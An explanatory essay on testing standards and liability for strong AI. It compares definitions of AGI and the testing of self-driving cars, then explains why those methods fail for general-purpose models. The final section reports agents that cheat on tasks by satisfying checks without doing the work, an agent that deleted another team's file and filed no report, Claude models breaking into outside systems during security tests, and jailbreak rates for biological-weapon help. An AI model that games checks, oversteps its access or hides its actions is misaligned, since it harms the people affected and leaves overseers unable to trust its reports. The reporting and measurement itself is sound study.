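# Testing standards for strong AI that does not yet exist, and what their absence means for liability

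## What is the problem, and is it true that strong AI does not exist?

Companies test cars, drugs and aircraft before selling them, and when one of these products hurts somebody, the test records often end up in court. The injured person's lawyers look for a test the company skipped or failed, and the company's lawyers point to the ones it passed. Both sides can argue this way because engineers and regulators have worked out over decades how to test a car or a drug properly. There is far less agreement about how to test artificial intelligence (AI), which is newer. Strong AI, meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, is harder still, because it is debatable whether anyone could define a proper test before such a system exists. The answer affects liability, the law on who pays for harm.

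### Testing standards and kinds of liability

A testing standard is an agreed statement of what to test, how to test it and what result is good enough. A frontal crash test, for example, measures how well a car protects the people in its front seats. The car is run into a rigid barrier at a fixed speed, say 35 miles an hour, with dummies belted into the seats and sensors in their heads, chests and legs. It passes if the sensor readings stay within set limits. An engineer who reports that a car "did well" against a wall, with no fixed speed and no limits on the readings, has described a demonstration, and a judge could not tell from it whether the car passed.

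The standard of care is the level of caution that courts require of someone whose acts may harm others. Judges commonly describe it as what a reasonable person or carmaker would have done in the same position. Negligence is liability for harm caused by falling short of that standard. A carmaker that never tests a new model's brakes in the wet is probably negligent if a driver crashes in the rain because of a fault that testing would have revealed.

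Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives. The law on dangerous products adds the idea of a design defect, which is a flaw in the design and therefore in every unit made. Placing a fuel tank where any rear-end collision will rupture it is a design defect, whereas a bolt missing from a single car is a manufacturing defect.

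### The argument

Stated as an argument, the worry about strong AI has three premises:

1. To judge whether a developer took reasonable care, a court needs a testing standard.
2. Nobody can write a testing standard except for a known object, with known uses, known hazards and known failure rates.
3. Strong AI does not exist, so it is no such object.

It follows that there is no testing standard for strong AI, and that liability based on fault has nothing to measure a developer against.

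In practice, a court might excuse every developer, since no victim could name a test that the developer should have run, or it might find against every developer, since none could show that it had tested properly. Strict liability, at least in its pure form, avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to decide how careful the developer was. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to prefer strict liability for strong AI.

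Each premise is open to challenge. Courts may manage without a formal standard, and engineers may be able to write one that tests abilities instead of a finished machine. The premise that strong AI does not exist looks safest, but it needs checking first, because if it is false the argument fails.

### Earlier versions of the worry

Parts of the argument go back at least to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), which made it from a legal perspective. Courts have to wait for somebody to sue, and in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) people generally sue after the harm, so legal standards for a new technology start to form only once it has hurt someone. A regulator can act sooner, but Scherer doubted how much that would help with AI, because an agency staffed with experts on current systems might lack the expertise to judge the next generation.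 He also allowed that further research, or even use by the public, might be the only way to learn which types of AI are harmful.

Scherer's other difficulty was foreseeability. One of his examples is C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from tissue samples. Its results showed that the supportive tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancerous cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. The designers wanted the program to find things that people had missed, so in a sense they intended the surprise, though they could not have said in advance what it would be. Such surprises are welcome in a cancer study but a problem in a safety test, because a tester cannot list a hazard that nobody has thought of. Scherer conceded that the surprises up to 2016 had been confined to narrow tasks, such as a strange move by a chess program, but he expected them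 to widen as systems became more versatile.

Some systems keep learning after release from experiences their makers cannot control. He also saw that a court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original actor from liability, and that the victim might then recover nothing.

The same thought appeared in AI-safety writing as a question about when to start work. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. One proposal was to wait, on the grounds that later efforts would fit AGI better as it took shape. This is close to the premise about known objects, but applied to research instead of testing. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected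 waiting because they thought that several lines of safety research were already open, and that early study might show whole classes of design to be unsafe before anyone had invested much in them. They did accept that legislation tends to lag behind technology.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) argues more strongly that future AGI is unknown, but does not accept that this makes safety research pointless. It says researchers could only guess at a future AGI's technology, algorithms and structure, though they could already make some abstract predictions. It compares safety research to putting up earthquake-proof buildings in a city where the chance of an earthquake is fairly low. It adds that even with a full blueprint, an AGI's behaviour might be hard to predict, because both the design and the behaviour could be very complex. This last point is a problem for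 the three-premise argument, which treats "does not exist" as the reason the object is unknown. If the review is right, a strong AI could exist, with its full design available, and still not be known in the way a test-writer needs.

### What "strong AI" refers to

In an older, philosophical use, "strong AI" is John Searle's 1980 term for the view that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind and understand things, not just simulate a mind. Philosophers still disagree about that view, but a court can decide a claim for damages without settling the question. A system that wires a customer's savings to the wrong account does the same damage whether or not it understands what money is. Doubts about machine minds therefore do not support the premise that strong AI, in the sense that matters for testing, does not exist.

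That sense concerns ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy list "strong AI" among the terms closely related to AGI, and the two are close enough here that definitions of AGI can serve to test the premise that strong AI does not yet exist.

The US government has recently made the terminology more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials presented it alongside an accord with the industry, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order uses the term so broadly that it would cover a spam filter. According to Giella (2026),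 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under federal statute, which is a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans have set.

So a federal agency's announcement of a programme in Super Intelligence is not evidence either way about whether strong AI has arrived. Usage also varies. Giella found both terms on the websites of several agencies, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would adopt the new term only for a model that was close to real superintelligence or had reached it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the federal order also gave the president's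 science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November. Lawyers will have to check what the phrase means in each federal document that uses it.

### How near the published definitions put today's systems

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed an early scheme called "Levels of AGI". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it separates depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). Its lasting contribution was probably to treat AGI as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

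*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes much further towards measurement. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, using tasks adapted from those that psychologists set for people. A score of 100% means AGI. The test leaves out physical skills and the kind of specialised know-how that employers pay for.

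Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models from the company OpenAI:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
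| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by thirty points in about two years, but none of that came from long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information learned from experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. With equal weights, a system with no lasting memory and full marks everywhere else would score 90%. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should be called a general intelligence, whatever its total score. Many models compensate by reading very long inputs or looking things up in an external store, which he regards as faking persistence.

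*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds a different fault in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The definition leaves out independent action and does not make clear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. This omission is serious for liability because a model that answers an accountant's questions could earn the same score as one that runs the accounts overnight, which can do much more damage before anyone notices.

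In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, meaning the ability to act independently, with generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. This is a stricter requirement than matching a well-educated adult. He objects that "human-level" is vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which of their capabilities. He also wants developers of systems that combine all three properties to face strict liability, and developers of more limited systems to be protected from it. Under such a law, a judge would have to decide whether a particular model was an AGI, and the choice of definition could decide the case.

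The scores above stop at GPT-5, and a measurement from 2025 is a poor guide to the models of December 2026. The strongest models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The mathematical results do not show that strong AI now exists on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. A higher total would require better memory, vision and hearing, and mathematical proofs are not evidence of improvement in those abilities.

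The premise that strong AI does not exist was plainly true when Scherer wrote, but its truth now depends on the definition. If strong AI requires only competence at a wide range of difficult intellectual work, there is a reasonable case that it already exists. Under Aguirre's definition, or Reynolds's requirement of lasting memory, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence than the achievements in software and mathematics provide. The stricter reading seems better for a system that can do *nearly any* intellectual task a person can, and nobody has yet shown that strong AI exists in that sense. Even so, the premise is a weak foundation for a legal argument.

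A single event is also unlikely to settle whether strong AI exists. Scherer recalls that people once considered playing chess well a sign of intelligence. When a computer beat the best human player in 1997, they decided that chess had never been a good sign of it. John McCarthy, widely credited with coining the term "artificial intelligence", complained that people stopped calling something AI as soon as it worked.

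The scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised also looks like a testing standard, with a list of things to test, a way to test them and a pass mark, but the pass mark is for generality. A developer could learn that its model had scored 100% and still not know how often the model would give dangerous medical advice or delete a customer's files. Even if everyone agreed on what strong AI is, the question of how to test its safety would remain.

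### If someone declares that strong AI has arrived

If a court or a regulator accepted such a declaration tomorrow, engineers could run the system, record its failures and write a standard for it, but its developer would meanwhile be training a successor. Rulemaking would add to the delay. According to Scherer, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule must prepare an analysis, get approval from a central review office and call for public comment. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may already have caused harm or gone out of date.

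A committee writing safety tests around GPT-4 in 2023 would have had little reason to consider the hazards of a machine that holds spoken conversations or works through unfamiliar problems, because GPT-4 scored zero in the table for both hearing and on-the-spot reasoning. Two years later, GPT-5 scored six points for hearing and seven for on-the-spot reasoning. OpenAI could have run the committee's tests on GPT-5 and passed them honestly without testing these new abilities.

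The argument cannot rest on novelty alone, because every new car is also a system that did not exist when somebody wrote the crash test. The old test still measures something that matters, since a new car still carries human bodies into the same sort of barrier. General-purpose AI, by contrast, means existing models that people can put to many uses the maker did not choose. A new generation of these models can bring new abilities, and with them new uses and new ways to fail. This is a matter of degree. A minor update may be so similar to its predecessor that last year's tests still work, and a developer who wanted to rely on the argument would have to show that its model was a larger step than that.

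The argument is therefore stronger if its third premise is that the next generation of models does not exist yet and its developers cannot fully list what it will be able to do. That is true whenever someone writes a test, whereas "strong AI does not exist" can become false, and by some definitions it may already be false. The argument then also covers ordinary commercial models. A judge who hears a case in 2029 about a model released in 2028 may well be looking at tests written with 2026 models in mind.

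## How are self-driving cars tested, and against what standard?

Self-driving cars have come further towards agreed testing standards than other machines that run on AI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities without drivers, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. Their history is a good check on the premise that people can write testing standards only for known objects, because twenty years ago a car that drove itself through city traffic was not a known object either.

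This section covers cars that drive without requiring a person to watch the road. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, the subject of the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*, are a different product because a person is supposed to watch the road while using them.

### Why driving is a testable task

A self-driving car's only job is to get from one place to another without hitting anything or breaking traffic laws. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) divided that job into four functions. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, the sensors have to pick up the shape (sensing), the software has to recognise a pedestrian (perception) and decide to brake (planning), and the car has to apply the brakes (control). Engineers can test each function separately and then test the whole car.

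The maker also limits the job by choosing the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it intends its vehicle to drive. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain. A company that keeps its cars to dry city streets doesn't have to show that they can drive in a blizzard, but it does have to make sure that they stay off the road in one.

The harms are also easy to count. Police have recorded crashes, injuries and deaths for decades, and governments estimate how many miles people drive, so self-driving cars can be compared with a known rate of harm for human drivers on the same streets. Few other uses of AI have a human baseline like this.

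Even within a limited domain, a self-driving car can meet unexpected situations, such as a loose mattress on a dry city street or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way up a one-way road. Developers look for such cases in computer simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. NHTSA described these as a repeating cycle rather than stages that a car passes once. When a test car encounters something unusual in traffic, its developer can recreate the scene in simulation, vary it, improve the software and test it on the road again.

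Simulation also lets a developer study crashes that nobody would stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will rarely start such a crash, but avoiding one that somebody else starts takes skill. Both results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

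### How many miles are enough?

The most obvious way to test a self-driving car is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. A short calculation shows how far it would have to drive.

Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of causing or suffering a fatal failure in any given mile. The probability that it gets through one mile without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it gets through *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if each mile carries the same independent risk. Now suppose that the car has finished *n* miles with no failure at all. To claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below *p*, the tester needs *n* to be so large that a car with a rate of exactly *p* would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

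(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is very close to −3, and for a small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*. So:

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

A car with a failure rate of *p* would average three failures over that distance, so it would rarely have none.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015.

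The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. It assumes no deaths, and driving that far without one would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Stronger claims take many more miles to prove. The table gives the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated, all at 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
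| Human rate per 100 million miles, for comparison | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| The cars' rate is no higher than that, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars' rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

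The distances shrink from left to right because precision depends on how many events the tester has counted. To know a rate to within 20%, a tester needs about 96 events, whatever the event is. Human drivers have 96 reported injuries in about 125 million miles, but 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A very safe car's rate is therefore harder to measure than a dangerous one's, because there are so few events to count.

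Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. They recommended simulation, limited pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but warned that some uncertainty would still remain.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover about 22 million miles a year, whereas Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the company's pace at more than 4 million miles a week. RAND was right that nobody could drive that far before release. Waymo accumulated its miles by running a taxi service, so members of the public were in and around the cars while it gathered the evidence.

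Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer with an injured pedestrian.

Chance could easily have changed a count as small as three, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than the expected 58, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap. Whether 58 is the right number to expect depends on how Waymo built its human benchmark.

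### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers built their benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo mostly uses, which excludes freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Because location makes such a large difference, Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

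Waymo also had to correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injuries accordingly. It made no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Both the Waymo and human rates count vehicles involved in crashes per mile, regardless of who was at fault.

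Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo quotes, finds the conclusions more convincing because the results are consistent across cities. The critics' main objections, which Quartz relayed from the *Los Angeles Times*, are that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, that the data include few of the worst crashes, and that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or studies with its partners.

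The complaint about independence is partly fair. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, the company publishes its data for others to check, and journals have reviewed its methods. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that no national rule requires companies to report miles driven, and that Waymo's competitors publish few or no mileage figures. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a competitor's crash rate. Waymo's count of serious crashes also has a gap. The company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which would still be large.

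A more basic limitation is that the human benchmark includes everyone on the road, even drunk and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes. Beating this benchmark is good for public health, but it does not prove that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver when it tests collision avoidance, but it cannot do this for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance data offer a partial substitute. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

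The total also pools every version of the software that has driven without a human. A newly released version will have driven none of the 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges this and says it judges each new release by a separate internal process before the cars use it.

Some failures hardly appear in crash rates. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company also suspended its freeway service, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*). Any driving examiner would fail a car for passing a stopped school bus, but the crash count doesn't include it if the car hits no one.

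### Why the deaths are still too few to judge

The similarity between Waymo's 271 million miles and the 275 million in the RAND calculation means very little. The formula 3/*p* works only if there have been no failures, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reported another fatal crash that September. A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo, which the company said was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then ran him over and fled.

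Both deaths have to be counted, even though on these accounts the Waymo cars did nothing wrong. The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths in which a blameless driver was waiting at a light. A fair comparison would have to exclude such deaths from both sides, and national death rates are not broken down by fault. The tester therefore needs the general version of the formula, which uses the probability that a car with rate *p* would have *no more than* the observed number of failures. The 3 in 3/*p* becomes about 4.7 after one death and about 6.3 after two. At the 2013 national rate, two deaths raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 578 million.

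That national rate is a poor comparison for Waymo because it covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and because it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. It does give a sense of scale, since it implies about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is statistically indistinguishable from two. Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it instead groups them with serious injuries. If its cars had half the human death rate, the RAND method implies that proving it would take about 1.1 billion miles, or roughly four more years at the present pace.

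The count will keep growing in the meantime. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. He died after the June cut-off, in a city that Waymo's comparison does not cover.

### Standards for judging a car before release

Developers can use mileage to assess software once it is on the road, but they need other evidence to decide whether to release it. Three voluntary standards address what that evidence should be.

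ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Older safety standards for vehicle electronics concentrated on broken components and would not have caught this. Under ISO 21448, the developer sorts driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. The developer then reduces the risk in the known hazardous situations and searches for unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO 21448 therefore assumes that the list of hazards is incomplete, whereas the premise about known objects assumes that a standard needs a complete list.

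UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that its car will not hit pedestrians at crossings. The developer would explain how the sensors and software prevent this and what happens if a sensor fails, and would provide evidence including simulations, track tests and road data. UL 4600 sets out what the case has to address and how an independent assessor can check it, but does not prescribe an engineering method or a minimum number of miles.

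IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the assumptions that a self-driving car's software makes about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The software needs these assumptions because a car that allowed for every physically possible action by everyone nearby could not move. The standard lists the minimum assumptions that a developer has to consider about reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but leaves the numerical values open. Much of the car's safety depends on those values. For example, a car will follow too closely if its developer assumes that everyone else brakes gently.

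Another engineering body, SAE, set out to define measures of driving performance but planned to let regulators and the market decide which scores were acceptable. These organisations could agree on what to examine much sooner than on what result was good enough. Car industry engineers helped write the standards, but as of 2025 no manufacturer had publicly committed to conform to them. To encourage manufacturers to do so, some lawyers propose giving those that conform partial protection in court.

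### Why the US agency called a federal standard "premature"

US federal vehicle safety standards are much stricter in form. Each sets a minimum level of performance and a precise, repeatable test for it, such as a crash test. In December 2020, NHTSA said it "may be premature" to write such standards for how well an automated system drives.

The agency reasoned that to write such a standard it needs engineering research, then a measure of the right aspect of performance, and then a pass mark. If it acted before it understood the technology, it might choose a measure that missed what matters for safety. Manufacturers would then design for the test, the public would trust cars that had passed it, and better designs that did badly on it might never reach the road. If the agency had required cars to stay within a few inches of the centre of their lane, for example, the rule would have been easy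 to test but would have penalised a car that moved over to give a cyclist more room.

NHTSA also asked the public how it could write regulations before any automated driving technology was on the market against which to measure the required performance, a question close to the three-premise argument. No such vehicle was then on sale in the United States, but companies were testing them in 40 states and the District of Columbia, and one was already giving rides around Phoenix with no safety driver. For dangers that appeared in the meantime, the agency planned to rely on its power to investigate defects and have them fixed, which applies after a fault appears.

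A critic could reply that waiting is also risky, since people share the road with the cars while the regulator learns. The agency's worry about choosing the wrong measure still seems to me a good reason not to set a single numerical test in 2020, but it is a weaker reason for having no entry requirement at all.

### The rules of 2024 and 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already applied a similar standard to people, who commit careless driving if they fall below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's comparison with the average motorist cannot prove that its cars meet it. The standard is also not numerical,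 so someone still has to decide what a careful and competent driver would have done when, for example, a mattress fell off the van in front.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two related documents on self-driving vehicles. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

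To show this, a manufacturer must first set up a safety management system, which is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement, and have it audited. It must then define the operational design domain, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and provide evidence that the simulations are credible. It assembles the results into a safety case that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are in service, it must monitor them, report safety problems to the authorities and keep recorded driving data available for inspection.

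The rules contain few pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, found general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative said her country's own regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

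This approach can cover a new design without a new rule, but it leaves more to judgement. Two assessors can disagree about the same safety case in a way that two engineers reading the same crash-test sensor would not. The UN rules only partly meet the strict definition of a testing standard, because they specify what a manufacturer has to examine and which kinds of test it has to use, but define only loosely what result is good enough.

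The global regulation does not automatically change American law, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt it. NHTSA now wants something closer to a traditional standard. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026, in a story republished by Claims Journal, that the agency planned to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and objective tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer could know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complied. He hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation promised the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" that September in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The government's regulatory calendar scheduled only a request for public comment for October 2026, so a binding federal test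 is not imminent.

Waymo's predecessor was on public roads by 2009, more than a decade before UL 4600 and 17 years before the UN rules, so the people who wrote those documents had real vehicles and failures to learn from. This partly supports the premise about known objects. But the standards apply equally to cars that nobody has designed yet, and they deal with unknown hazards by requiring manufacturers to look for them before release and keep looking afterwards.

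## Why do the methods used for cars not carry over to general-purpose AI?

The new car standards rely on conditions that mostly don't hold for general-purpose AI. Driving is testable because it has a limited domain, human drivers to compare against and crash records, and few people on the road are trying to make the car fail. A developer of general-purpose AI could still search for unlisted hazards, as the car standards require.

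### Unlimited uses and no one person to compare with

Waymo can keep its cars off snowy roads. The developer of a general-purpose model may forbid some uses, such as help with weapons, but it doesn't list the permitted ones. One customer uses the model to write wedding speeches while another connects it to a hospital's appointment system. The developer may never learn about the hospital, so it cannot test the model there.

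This is a serious gap because a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they examined how far engineers can prove the safety of software for aircraft, railways and similar uses. They noted that the same operating system can do much worse at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one setting and predict its failure rate in another, because nobody could measure how demanding a setting was. They were discussing software that engineers wrote line by line, whereas developers train today's models on vast amounts of data, which probably makes the prediction harder.

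Recent test results show how much depends on the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own AI safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary computer tasks by satisfying whatever checks the work without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one run, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

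OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's newest models were among the strongest in a different test of whether an agent resists hidden instructions in the material it reads. A company that wanted an agent to read emails from strangers could choose badly if it looked only at the cheating scores.

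A human benchmark is also harder to find. The UN rules can compare a car with a competent human driver, but "as well as a competent human" means little for a general-purpose model until somebody specifies the job. The natural comparison is with a nurse or doctor for medical questions, and with a bookkeeper for the accounts. For some conduct there is no human record to compare with. The police know roughly how often drivers hit pedestrians, but nobody records how often office workers delete a colleague's data while tidying a disk. Models also combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that no employee does. GPT-5, for example, is excellent at mathematics but has no lasting memory.

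### Harms that are hard to count

A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report. If a chatbot gives a patient bad advice about a drug, the patient may never find out it was bad, and the doctor who treats the consequences may not know that a chatbot was involved.

Public counts of AI agent failures are poor. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the evaluation organisation METR maintains, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has many more entries, 3,607, because it collects complaints from public posts and uses an AI model to sort them. It rates 121 of these reports as severe but describes them all as unverified. Neither project can supply a failure rate, because that would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble.

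There is good evidence that a developer with full records can count a well-defined harm, though not easily. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. As *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains, that search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A scan can find break-ins because they leave web addresses in the record, but bad medical advice is harder to find because it looks much like good advice.

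Other harms are too severe to measure by waiting for them to happen, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. Waymo's engineers can learn from crashes because most are minor. For weapons, testers have to measure an earlier step. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons breaks through a model's safeguards, and reports 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Estimating from these rates how many people would be harmed is guesswork, and replacing the guess with data would require real attacks.

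### Thirty million clean trials

Suppose, though, that a developer can recognise a particular harm and wants to show that its model commits it less than once in 10 million tasks. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million tasks a day could still produce ten such acts daily. By the 3/*p* rule from the calculation about road deaths, the developer needs about 30 million tasks in a row without a failure.

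Thirty million test runs are feasible for short questions, and a popular chatbot probably handles more than that in a day. Long tasks take much more time and money. In a recent security test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the quickest successful run took over five hours and used about $50 of computing. Thirty million runs like that would cost about $1.5 billion.

Even a perfect result would prove less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a tester should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, if the tester starts with no opinion about it. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

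*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A model that has completed 30 million tasks without a failure therefore has an even chance of completing the next 30 million without one, and its users might give it that many within a day.

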